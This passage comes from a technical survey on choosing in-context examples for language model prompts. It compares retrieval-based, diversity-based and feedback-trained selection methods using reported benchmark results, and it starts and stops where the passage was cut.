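| English, KATE | 84.4 | 86.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| English, retriever trained on the task | 90.6 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| Turkish, random | 76.8 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 78.8 |
| Turkish, KATE | 81.6 | 79.4 | 69.8 | 82.0 |
| Turkish, retriever trained on the task | 87.0 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 85.2 |

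KATE beat random examples in all eight comparisons. In English, its lead was only 2.2 to 2.4 points for three of the models, and with 500 test sentences, any one of these differences could be due to chance. The gains were larger in Turkish, and largest for GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in both languages. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these results are little evidence of how much retrieval adds to a current model.

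General embeddings compare whole sentences, but two sentences about the same illness can express different relations. Aidynkyzy and colleagues therefore scored pairs of training sentences by the similarity of their text, marked terms and relation labels, weighted equally. They then fine-tuned an embedding model to bring the most similar pairs closer together and push the least similar apart. This training needs labels but no answers from the language model, unlike training on the model's feedback. At test time the relation is unknown, so the score uses only the sentence and the two terms. The trained retriever improved on KATE by 1.4 to 6.2 points.

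### Similarity in how to solve the problem

For multi-step problems, examples with similar wording can mislead the model. In *GraphIC*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem about a hiker on a 12-mile trail who walks four miles in the first hour and two in the second. The task is to find how fast she must walk the rest to average four miles per hour overall. Retrieval with text embeddings found one problem about a hike and one about a relay race, which asked for a time and a distance. With those examples in the prompt, the model wrongly concluded that she had no time and no distance left.

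The better examples were about stuffing envelopes and pricing toys. In one, Rachel has eight hours to stuff 1,500 envelopes and stuffs 135 and 141 in the first two hours. To finish on time, she must stuff (1,500 − 135 − 141) / (8 − 2) = 204 per hour. The hiker's problem has the same structure. The whole trail should take 12 / 4 = 3 hours, so she must walk the rest at (12 − 4 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 6 miles per hour. The model found this answer when given these examples.

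Skill-KNN, from An and colleagues, retrieves examples by method, using descriptions of the method in words. People first write a short description of the skill required for each of 16 examples. For a question about how many different colleges a football team's players attended, the skill described is joining two tables and counting the distinct values in a column. A language model then writes such descriptions for the rest of the pool and for each test input, and Skill-KNN compares the descriptions using ordinary embedding similarity.

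The model's descriptions vary with the order of the 16 examples, so two variants of the method shuffle the examples and collect several descriptions of each input. One variant averages the embeddings of each input's descriptions before comparing inputs. The other compares every description of the test input with every description of a pool member and keeps the highest similarity.

On Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, GPT-4 wrote a correct query for 76.1% of questions with random examples and 76.7% with examples retrieved by the question's wording. Basic Skill-KNN raised this to 81.3%, and averaging raised it to 82.7%. The test questions used different databases from the pool, so examples that mentioned the same things helped little. An older code model did worse with similarly worded examples (67.6%) than with random ones (72.2%).

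GraphIC represents the method as a graph of steps, with an arrow from each step to the ones that depend on it. The pool examples come with worked solutions. For a test input, the model first writes a draft solution, which can contain mistakes because it serves only to find examples. Let xᵢ be the embedding of step i, such as "divide", and zᵢ the sum of the embeddings of the steps it directly depends on. For each pool example, the method finds the matrix W, of fixed overall size, that maximises

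A(W; graph) = Σ over steps i of zᵢᵀ W xᵢ.

W then records which steps tend to follow which in that example. The similarity is the value of the same sum, computed with W from the pool example and the graph of the test input. The full method also lets zᵢ draw on earlier steps and the starting point. The score is not symmetric. A long problem may contain all the steps of a short one and so help solve it, while the short one may help little with the long one.

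Fu and colleagues compared selection methods on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming tasks and a set of logic puzzles, with eight examples per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.5% with random examples, 64.8% with text embeddings, 66.1% with BM25 and 70.8% with GraphIC. GPT-4o mini averaged 75.5% with random examples and 78.3% with GraphIC. Skill-KNN averaged slightly less than random selection with both models, so its success on database queries did not carry over to these tasks, perhaps because its short descriptions leave out the order of the steps.

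Much of GraphIC's advantage over text embeddings came from rewriting the solutions as lists of steps. On the logic puzzles, Llama scored 73.8% with embeddings of the problem text, 82.5% with embeddings of the step lists and 84.3% with the full method. On one of the mathematics sets, the step lists raised the score from 74.2% to 78.3%, but random examples scored 78.9%. Both methods also require the language model to process each test input before answering it, which adds time and computation.

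### When the nearest examples repeat each other

Taking the top k scores each example independently, so if the pool contains many paraphrases of the same example, the prompt can fill up with them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The two most similar examples both add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow, but neither shows how to look up someone's manager, which is the only hard part. A less similar example, about a meeting with Doug and his boss, shows how to do that lookup.

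Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) subtracts a penalty for repetition. It picks the most similar example first, and then at each turn adds the candidate z with the highest value of

λ · sim(x*, z) − (1 − λ) · max over s in S of sim(z, s),

where S holds the examples chosen so far. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 1 this is ordinary retrieval. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) uses λ = 0.7 for ranking documents.

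Set coverage, the approach of Gupta and colleagues, asks instead whether the examples together cover each part of the test input:

cover(x*, S) = Σ over parts p of x* of max over z in S of c(p, z).

Here c(p, z) measures how well example z covers part p. In the main version, Set-BSR, the parts are the words or word fragments of the input. Each part has an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, and c(p, z) is the part's similarity to the closest word in z, divided by the number of parts. The formula has the same form as the coverage objective for global sets, with parts of one input in place of pool members, so greedy search has a similar guarantee. When no remaining candidate would add coverage, the search starts another round and covers the input again.

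A determinantal point process gives every possible set a probability that favours relevant and varied sets:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S), with L_ij = q_i · sim(i, j) · q_j.

The number q_i is the relevance of example i to x*, and L_S is the submatrix of L for the examples in S. For two examples, the determinant is q₁² q₂² (1 − sim²), which shrinks to zero as the examples become identical.

Suppose the shop wants two examples for "gift card balance" and has these candidates, with invented similarities:

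| Candidate | Similarity to the input | Similarity to A | Coverage of "gift", "card", "balance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gift card not working | 0.90 | – | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 |
| B: gift card won't work | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 |
| C: check my points balance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 |

Ordinary retrieval takes A and B. MMR with λ = 0.7 also starts with A. It then scores B at 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33 and C at 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.37, so it adds C. With λ = 0.8 it would have added B, so λ needs tuning.

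Set coverage, averaged over the three words, is 0.70 for A and B, because B adds nothing. For A and C it is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.90. With similarity to the input as relevance, the determinant for A and B is 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.06. For A and C it is 0.33, and for B and C, which also have a similarity of 0.40, it is 0.32. All three methods can therefore find the pair that shows both a gift-card problem and a question about a balance.

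MMR brought modest but steady gains in the tests by An and colleagues. With the same embeddings, it beat plain retrieval in 29 of 32 comparisons across four models. The largest gains, of 15 to 18 points, came on a dataset that tests new combinations of familiar words and structures.

Set-BSR did best on the same kind of problem. On semantic parsing, Codex averaged 61.2% when Gupta and colleagues ranked examples individually by word coverage, and 70.3% when they chose them as a set. On one test that required combinations that were rare in the pool, embedding similarity scored 11.9%, individual word coverage 31.5% and Set-BSR 61.2%.

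On tasks with a single question per input, choosing examples as a set rather than ranking them individually improved accuracy little or reduced it. On grade-school mathematics, Set-BSR scored 67.4%, slightly below the 68.1% for individual ranking. When a small model, GPT-Neo, classified film reviews, it scored 90.9% with individual ranking, 86.9% with random examples and only 61.5% with Set-BSR. An example chosen because it covers a word the other examples missed may not help the model judge a review's sentiment.

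Gupta and colleagues also tested CEIL, which trains a determinantal point process on feedback from GPT-Neo. With Codex, CEIL averaged 64.0%, compared with 58.5% for the trained retriever it builds on. With GPT-Neo, both averaged about 38%, so the determinantal point process helped only with Codex, the stronger model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset*, combine diversity and retrieval in a different way, for models that take images as well as text. Their method, CoDR, first cuts the pool down to a varied core of about 50 to 300 items. It clusters the pool and keeps more items from clusters that are spread out and far from the others. For each core item q′ and each pool member s, it then measures C(q′, s), how well the model answers q′ with s as its only example. At test time it scores every pool member by

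score(s) = Σ over q′ of sim(x*, q′) · C(q′, s) / Σ over q′ of sim(x*, q′).

The examples in the prompt therefore come from the whole pool, and the core only guides the choice. With four examples per prompt, switching from plain similarity to CoDR raised one model's accuracy at naming dog breeds from 54.4% to 66.3%, and another's from 37.0% to 41.4%. On questions about images, the gain was 6.0 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

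These gains came mainly from the measured scores rather than from diversity. When Wang, Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar items from the core itself, accuracy on dog breeds was 52.5% and 36.5%, slightly below plain retrieval from the whole pool. With a core of 300 and a pool of 12,000, measuring the scores requires 3.6 million runs of the model before the first test input. The reported time of about four seconds per input does not include these runs.

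### Two checks on a reported gain

A retrieval method can score well because the pool contains reworded versions of the test questions. Liu and colleagues describe a success on the question "The Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan is modelled on which garden?", where the prompt contained almost the same question and its answer. GPT-3 only had to copy the answer, so some of the gain on Natural Questions probably came from facts in the retrieved examples rather than from demonstrations of how to answer.

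The remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the pool and test again. In document search, *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues, 2022) found that 69% of one benchmark's queries had near-duplicates in a common training set. Training on these near-duplicates could change which search system scored highest.

Mishra and colleagues ran this check on examples in prompts by excluding every example with a similarity of 0.85 or more to the test input. Scores fell by at most 0.8 points. But when they excluded all examples from the same manifesto as the test sentence in the manifesto task, the lead of retrieved examples over random ones shrank from 15.5 points to 8.7 with Mistral-7B, and from 8.0 to 3.4 with the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

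A prompt printed in the paper suggests why. The test sentence and all eight retrieved examples were about the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. The examples had six different labels, and only the fourth had the correct one. Mistral gave the test sentence the label of the nearest example, which was wrong. The embeddings had matched the party's name and style more than the policy.

Whether to count the gain from shared sources depends on how people will use the system. If coders label part of each manifesto by hand and leave the rest to the model, examples from the same manifesto will be available, so the higher score is the right one. For a new party's manifesto, the lower score is a better guide. An online shop receives the same searches repeatedly, so removing every repeat would make its test harder than real use.

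The other check is to take a vote among the retrieved labels, without a language model. The prediction is the most common label among the k neighbours, or the label with the greatest total weight if nearer neighbours count for more. If the vote does as well as the model, the gain comes from the search and the labels.

In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the vote achieved 74 to 93% of Mistral's gain from retrieval on two of the three datasets. On the third, the gain was too small to calculate a percentage. On the test sets, the models beat the vote in five of six comparisons, but only by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

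Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found that language models had no average advantage over the vote. They tested four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 19 datasets of table rows, such as medical and financial records, and gave each model the same eight neighbours as the vote. The vote was right on 85.5% of rows and the best model, Gemma3-27B, on 85.3%, which is not a clear difference. The other three models were 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points behind the vote. This may be a hard test for language models, because distances between rows of numbers are unusually informative.

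Both studies found that a language model can be more accurate than a vote among the retrieved neighbours when their labels are divided, but is less accurate when more of them agree. When all eight neighbours of a manifesto sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. When the two leading labels had almost equal support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. On the table rows, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 points when no label had more than four of the eight neighbours. When five of the eight agreed, all four models did worse than the vote, one of them by 9.9 points.

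To save computation, a system could therefore accept the vote when the neighbours agree and call the model only when they don't. The threshold for agreement would need testing on the task, and it might be worth calling a stronger model than these on more of the cases.

*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini gave the same answer as the vote on 82% of news articles whose retrieved examples had mixed labels. This doesn't prove that the model merely counts labels, because two methods that are both usually right will usually agree. Changing the labels while keeping the texts gives stronger evidence. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the retrieved examples and looked at the inputs that a model had previously given either label. With no definitions or label list in the prompt, 44 to 91% of those answers switched to the other label, depending on the model and dataset.

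Voting among the nearest neighbours compares much less well with GPT-3 when the answer is not one of a few labels. On Natural Questions, copying the nearest example's answer scored 24.0, against 40.0 for KATE, and on describing table cells it scored half as much as GPT-3 with random examples. On film reviews, the vote was no better than guessing with plain RoBERTa embeddings, but it reached 92.5% with embeddings from a RoBERTa fine-tuned on sentiment, one point below GPT-3 with the same neighbours.

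## Choosing examples by their measured effect on the model

An example can closely resemble the test input and still push the model towards the wrong answer. For instance, the search "gift card balance" belongs in the shop's class *help*. Suppose the embeddings of "gift card not working" and "£50 gift card" are equally close to its embedding. With no examples, the model gives *help* a probability of 0.40. Adding "gift card not working" and its label to the prompt raises the probability to 0.75, while adding "£50 gift card" and its label lowers it to 0.25. We can find this difference by running the model with each example, even though their similarity scores are the same.

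The utility of an example is the change it makes to the probability of the right answer. For an example e and an input x with correct output y,

u(e, x) = P(y | e, x) − P(y | x).

In this invented case, the utilities are 0.35 and −0.15. Utility also depends on what else is in the prompt. *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (Li and Qiu, 2023) describes two labelled film reviews that gave accuracies of 82.0% and 85.3% when each was the only example, but 56.0% when both were in the prompt.

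The correct answer y is unknown for a real test input, so selection methods measure utility on inputs with known answers. For global examples, they average the utility over many such inputs. For local examples, they usually train a second, less compute-intensive model to predict which examples will help with a new input.

### Averaging over many random prompts

Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, score each example by the company it does well in:

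1. Take a pool of 1,000 examples and a separate validation set of 50 labelled inputs per class.
2. Draw about 50,000 random prompts of three or four examples each.
3. Measure the accuracy of every prompt on the validation set.
4. Score each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it.
5. Keep the 20 examples with the highest scores, with equal numbers from each class.

Each example appears in 150 to 200 prompts, so the effects of its position and of the other examples in the prompt largely average out. On film reviews, for instance, the accuracy of random prompts with GPT-J had a standard deviation of 11 points, so an average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.8 points.

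Chang and Jia compared random prompts drawn from the 20 chosen examples with random prompts drawn from the whole pool. With the chosen examples, average accuracy over five classification datasets rose from 65.2% to 72.4% for GPT-J and from 63.8% to 72.0% for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. Bad prompts also became rarer, and on news topics the worst of 50 prompts for OPT-13B scored 83.6% instead of 64.2%. Scoring each example by its accuracy as the only example in the prompt gained just two points on average, which again suggests that an example's effect has to be measured in prompts that contain other examples.

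The chosen examples had no obvious common feature. They were no more varied than random ones, and neither their length nor how predictable their wording was to the model explained their scores. In one experiment, Chang and Jia paired every input with every possible label, including wrong ones, and used the scores to choose which pairs to keep. Prompts made from the chosen pairs still beat random prompts with correct labels by 5.7 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, half the chosen pairs had the wrong label, and correcting those labels lowered accuracy by 1.9 points with GPT-J and 0.4 with OPT-13B.

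Such examples might work only because of some quirk of the model on one dataset. Chang and Jia checked this by testing examples on data that differed from the pool they came from. With examples chosen from single sentences of film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy on full-length IMDb reviews rose from 86.5% to 90.5%, and the accuracy of its worst prompt rose from 63.6% to 84.8%. OPT-13B gained 4.3 points. The gains were smaller on yes-or-no questions that people had edited slightly, at 2.3 points for GPT-J and 0.3 for OPT-13B.

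The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With two classes, testing 50,000 prompts on 100 validation inputs takes five million answers from the model. The longest run took over 500 hours on one graphics processor. Preliminary tests suggested that the method needs at least 10,000 prompts.

### Fewer runs of the model

Li and Qiu reduce the computation by dropping unpromising examples early. Their method, LENS, looks for "support examples", named after the few training points that determine the boundary of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It first measures the utility of every pool example on a small random sample of labelled inputs. It then discards the lower-scoring half or two-thirds, doubles or triples the sample to match, and repeats until 500 examples remain. The surviving examples are therefore measured on the most inputs.

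LENS then searches for a good combination of examples. It represents each example by its utilities on the sampled inputs, so two examples count as similar if they help with the same inputs, whatever their wording. It starts with eight candidate prompts and repeatedly changes them, either by replacing a random example with one that has high utility and little similarity to the others in the prompt, or by shuffling the order. It tests the new prompts on 100 validation inputs and keeps the best eight.

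On eight classification datasets, GPT-2 Large averaged 44.2% with random examples and 69.8% with LENS. Testing 640 random prompts on the same validation inputs and keeping the best reached only 50.1%, so most of the gain came from the guided search. But GPT-2 Large is very weak by current standards. It scored 45.6% with no examples, so random examples did not help it, and gains of this size are weak evidence of how much LENS would help a model that already benefits from random examples.

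FEEDER, the method in *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, shrinks the pool before any other method selects from it. It relies on two definitions. Example a is sufficient for example b if the model gets b wrong at first and right once a is in the prompt. It is necessary for b if the model gets b right with a in the prompt and wrong without it. The ideal pool would be the smallest one that still represents all the data, but N examples have 2^N subsets. FEEDER therefore compares examples in pairs:

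1. Put a in the prompt and ask the model to answer b, then do the reverse.
2. If each example leads to the right answer on the other, keep one of them.
3. If only one does, keep that one.
4. If neither does, keep both.

Further rounds can compare the surviving groups in the same way, but a single round worked well. A single round needs about one run of the model per pool example and can remove at most half the pool. Tests on models of 300 million to 8 billion parameters showed reductions of over 20% with no loss of performance, while the abstract in the conference proceedings gives a reduction of half.

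The pairwise check is looser than the definition because it doesn't require the model to have been wrong about b at first. FEEDER can therefore drop b just because the model already answered it correctly, which biases the remaining pool towards examples the model gets wrong.

### Selection as a bandit problem

In CASE, Purohit and colleagues treat the choice of examples as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing many slot machines with unknown payouts tries to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Each machine is a set of five examples, one from each of five clusters, and each pull tests a set on 20 validation questions.

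There are far too many sets to test, so CASE predicts the accuracy of a set S from the examples in it:

predicted accuracy = Σ over e in S of α(e) · s(e).

Here s(e) is the average similarity of example e to the validation questions, and α(e) is a weight that CASE learns from the tests so far. Since many sets share examples, one test improves the predictions for all of them. The search works like this:

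1. Keep a list of the ten leading sets and a shortlist of five challengers.
2. If the best challenger has a higher prediction than the weakest leader, swap them.
3. Draw five new sets at random, and keep the five best of these and the old challengers.
4. Find the leader and challenger whose order is least certain, and test the set that would tell most about it.
5. Update the weights, and stop when no challenger could plausibly beat a leader by more than a small margin.

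On grade-school mathematics, CASE needed 480 calls to the model, 87% fewer than the 3,619 that EXPLORA, an earlier method, needed. At 20 questions per test, 480 calls are enough for only 24 tests. On word problems about tables, CASE needed 1,420 calls and EXPLORA needed 9,986. On a set of algebra questions, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA, because EXPLORA always stops after ten rounds.

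The savings did not reduce accuracy. Across five reasoning datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 72.5% with CASE, 71.9% with EXPLORA, 66.0% with LENS, 63.7% with nearest neighbours and 61.6% with random examples. LENS beat random examples by 21 points on the word problems about tables, but the two averaged about the same on the other four datasets.

Purohit and colleagues also tried testing every candidate set once and keeping the winner, which averaged 68.5%. Each test had only 20 questions, so a single question changes the score by five percentage points, and a mediocre set can win by luck. Luck affects CASE less because it pools evidence across sets. But its formula adds up the examples' contributions, so it can't represent a pair like Li and Qiu's film reviews, which helped separately but did harm together.

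A variant of CASE chooses among the ten leading sets separately for each test question. It takes the set most similar to the question, samples several answers and returns the most common one. This averaged 77.6%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary nearest neighbours with the same voting step.

### Training a retriever on the model's reactions

A fixed set has to suit every input at once. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, instead trained a retriever to predict utility for each input. Their method is called EPR:

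1. For each training pair (x, y), use BM25 to find 50 other training examples whose outputs resemble y.
2. Put each of the 50 in a prompt on its own, and record the probability P(y | e, x) that a language model gives to the correct output.
3. Label the five examples with the highest probabilities as good and the five with the lowest as bad.
4. Train two encoders, one for inputs and one for examples, so that an input's embedding lies close to those of its good examples and far from those of its bad ones.
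5. At test time, retrieve the pool examples whose embeddings best match that of the new input.

P(y | x) is the same for all 50 candidates, so ranking them by P(y | e, x) is the same as ranking them by utility. Training minimises

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ],

where s⁺ is the match between the input and a good example, and each s⁻ is its match with a bad example or with an example that belongs to another input. All 50 candidates have outputs like the correct one, so the retriever can't separate good from bad by topic alone and has to learn finer differences.

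Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that turn requests or questions into formal commands or steps. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, both scored the candidates and answered the test inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs.

| Selection | Breaking questions into steps | Assistant commands | Calendar and similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
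| Embedding similarity | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Retriever trained on BM25 scores | 23.6 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Candidates ranked by true utility | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

The retriever trained on BM25 scores differs from EPR only in what counted as a good example, so EPR's lead of 8 to 14 points comes from the language model's feedback. The last row uses the correct answers to the test inputs, so no real system could match it, but it shows that the pool held much better examples than EPR found.

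Feedback on this scale takes a lot of computation. The first task has 44,000 training examples, so scoring 50 candidates for each takes 2.2 million runs of the model. After that, choosing examples takes no more computation than ordinary retrieval. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (2023) adds a stage by training a reward model on the language model's feedback and then using the reward model to train the retriever.

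### Judging random sets

EPR scores examples one at a time, although the prompt will contain several. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiSP, which draws whole sets of examples at random and uses a small model to judge whether each set will work.

During training, the method runs the language model on each input with many random sets of examples, each set containing one example per class. The share of correct answers determines which of four difficulty levels the input is assigned. A small classifier then learns to predict this level from the input's text. For each of the three easier levels, a judge learns to predict whether a given set of examples will lead to the right answer.

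For a new input, DiSP predicts the difficulty level and draws random sets until the judge accepts one or the budget runs out. If a random set works with probability ρ, the probability that at least one of K draws works is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. For ρ = 0.2, ten draws include a working set 89% of the time. If the judge rejects every set, DiSP uses a random one and adds a warning. For inputs at the hardest level, it skips the judge and does this immediately.

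DiSP's measurements also show how often the choice among random example sets matters. Averaged over five classification datasets, Llama 3-8B answered 69% of test inputs correctly with almost any set and 18% with almost none. Only for the remaining 13% did the result depend much on which set was drawn. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share was 10%. These figures cover only random sets with one example per class, so retrieved examples might still help the models answer some of the hardest inputs correctly.

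| Selection | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| UPRISE, a trained retriever | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

UPRISE and two other trained methods all scored lower than BM25 on average on both models. Training DiSP took an average of 6.7 minutes per dataset, compared with 13 to 157 minutes for those three. But the test sets appear to be small. Most scores on film reviews differ by multiples of about 0.7 points, which suggests roughly 150 inputs per dataset. DiSP's 2.8-point lead over BM25 on Llama 3-8B would then mean about 21 more correct answers out of 750.

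DiSP attached the warnings to 2.2% of inputs, and 88% of these were at the hardest level. But about a sixth of all inputs were at that level, so DiSP flagged only about one in nine of the hardest inputs.

### Predicting a shared label

*Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) predicts whether a pool example has the same label as the test input, on the assumption that such examples help most. Its selector is a logistic regression with two features, TF-IDF similarity and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. The selector learns from pairs of training examples and never calls the language model, so it doesn't measure utility.

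The learned weight on length was close to zero, so Meta-Sel ranks examples almost exactly as TF-IDF similarity would. On questions from bank customers, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% with Meta-Sel and 91.9% with TF-IDF similarity alone. Meta-Sel's results are therefore best read as results for word-based retrieval.

Meta-Sel's gains over random examples were very large for weak models on tasks with many classes. When Llama2-7B sorted the bank questions into 77 classes, its accuracy was 2.1% with five random examples and 81.1% with Meta-Sel. Five random examples can show at most five of the 77 labels, whereas retrieved examples will often include the right one. But on another dataset, with 150 classes, GPT-OSS-20B scored 91.6% with random examples and 84.6% with Meta-Sel. Wang and Jia suggest that retrieval misled the model by finding similar requests with different labels, such as setting a timer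 and setting a reminder.

### Asking a decision model

Another way to avoid measuring utility is to prompt a model to estimate it. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) retrieve the 20 nearest neighbours of an input and give them one at a time to a decision model of the kind that Bodner tested. Each prompt contains the task, the input, the candidate with its label, and the question of whether the candidate would be a useful example for classifying the input. They put the candidates with the highest probability of "true" in the final prompt.

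The experiments used two open-source decision models, JEV-9B and NeoJev-4B. The table shows average accuracy over five classification datasets with eight examples.

| Model giving the answer | Nearest neighbours | Reranked by JEV-9B | Reranked by NeoJev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.8 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

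The gains were 3.3 to 6.3 points for the two smallest models and 1.2 to 3.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter models. A large part of these gains came from a dataset of questions labelled by the type of answer they need. On that dataset, NeoJev-4B raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84.8% to 95.2%.

Song and colleagues also checked whether the examples JEV added were more useful than those it removed, by testing each as the only example in the prompt. With Llama-3.2-1B, the added examples were less useful on SST-2 (film reviews) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). On SST-2, accuracy with eight examples also fell, from 65.5% to about 61%, but the model scored 89.7% with no examples, so using none would have been better. On MNLI, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.1 points even though the added examples were less useful individually, which is another sign that examples' individual effects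 are a poor guide to their combined effect.

These gains may come more from the labels than from the decision model's judgement of which examples are useful. The decision model sees each candidate's label, so it can predict the answer and favour candidates with that label. If so, it would be simpler to have the decision model answer directly. A fair test would compare reranking with that option and, as in Bodner's experiments, with random texts that have the same labels as the chosen examples.

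Reranking takes 20 extra model calls per input. To avoid them, Song and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce JEV's scores from embeddings and searched for good combinations of four examples. This beat nearest neighbours by 0.4 to 3.7 points on the same four models. The network also gained 1.6 to 2.0 points on the two smallest models when it was trained without the dataset it was tested on, so it does not need retraining for each task.

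The same experiments give a second measurement of DiSP, with four examples per prompt. DiSP scored slightly lower than nearest neighbours on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B, and 1.2 points higher on Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues report two different averages for nearest neighbours, 78.5% and 74.8%, and DiSP's average of 76.1% is between them. DiSP's advantage over retrieval is therefore uncertain.

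### Is the extra work worth it?

Shu and Du (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for In-Context Learning*, compared six selection algorithms against random selection on LLaMA3-8B. They used five datasets and prompts with 4, 8, 10 or 20 examples. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the four prompt sizes. "LLM Retriever" is the method with a reward model, and CBDS chooses examples using concepts it learns from the task. The last column gives the total time for choosing examples and answering, measured on the paraphrase task.

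| Selection | Paraphrases | Does a text answer a question? | Common sense | Sentence endings | Film reviews | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.0 | 48.9 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 89.7 | 1.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.6 | 73.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 92.5 | 1.3 |
| CBDS | 69.8 | 52.8 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 88.0 | 7.3 |
| LLM Retriever | 75.6 | 72.4 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 93.7 | 13.6 |
| UPRISE | 75.5 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 92.4 | 6.7 |

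The two trained retrievers beat random choice in 39 of 40 comparisons. Shu and Du conclude that some sophisticated algorithms struggle to beat random choice, but most of the losses came from the "direct" and "channel" methods of Min and colleagues, which score labels rather than select examples and are not in the table. On film reviews, random choice did about as well as the selection algorithms, and with 20 examples it beat CBDS by 18.5 points.

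Their large leads on common sense and sentence endings should be treated with some caution. With random examples, the model scored close to chance on those tasks, which have five and four options respectively, so something in the set-up probably kept it from performing as well as it could. The times also exclude all training, which accounts for most of these methods' computation.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is the sensible first thing to try because it added only 0.2 seconds per input and won by 24.5 points on the question task. A trained retriever makes more sense when it will be used on enough inputs to justify the training, and when a test on the task shows a clear gain over plain retrieval.

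### From one model to another

Much of this evidence comes from small models. LENS chose its examples with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. DiSP's own tests and Shu and Du's comparison used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters for FEEDER, 13 billion for Chang and Jia, and 20 billion for Meta-Sel. Using these methods with a larger model would require measuring the examples' effects again on that model, unless examples chosen with a smaller model also work for it.

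Which examples score well often depends on the model. Chang and Jia compared scores for the same pool of examples on GPT-J and OPT-13B, and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. Scores correlated more closely for two models from the same family, OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, at 0.76 on film reviews and 0.42 on news topics. Any two models shared between one and four of their top 20 examples, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. Examples that suit several models may also be unusually reliable. The four film reviews selected for both GPT-J and OPT-13B gave accuracies of 87 to 90% on three models, averaged over different orderings.

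Examples chosen with one model keep part of their advantage on other models. The examples that LENS chose with GPT-2 Large beat random ones by 7 to 15 points on three other models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, compared with at least 23 points on GPT-2 Large. CASE gives the best evidence of transfer to a much stronger model, because its results on GPT-3.5-turbo used examples chosen with Mistral-7B. Examples chosen with Llama2-7B averaged 71.5%, a point less than those chosen with Mistral-7B.

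The evidence for EPR is mixed. Rubin and colleagues trained it on feedback from GPT-Neo and found that it did substantially better than other retrieval methods when GPT-3 and Codex, each with 175 billion parameters, gave the answers. But EPR did worse on average than BM25 and Set-BSR, which need no training, when Gupta and colleagues tested all three with Codex.

Rerankers that never use the answering model, such as Song and colleagues' small network, work with any model without new measurements. With two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, the network's gains over nearest neighbours were only 0.6 to 1.8 points. A team that wants to save money can use a small model to shortlist example sets, but it should compare the shortlisted sets, along with a random set and plain retrieval, on the answering model.

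## Dividing the prompt between global and local examples

If a prompt has room for n examples, every local example takes the place of a global one. *Dr.ICL* (2023) gives a reason to use both. Examples should convey the knowledge a particular question requires and how to do the task in general, but standard retrievers such as BM25 mostly find examples that supply only the knowledge. *Dr.ICL* addresses this by training a retriever on a language model's feedback. Choosing global and local examples separately needs no training, but it requires deciding how many of each to use.

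### Eleven examples for shopping searches

*Examples as the Prompt* tests mixed prompts on four tasks for which Amazon already had prompts in production.

| Task | What the model does | Labelled searches | Result with mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
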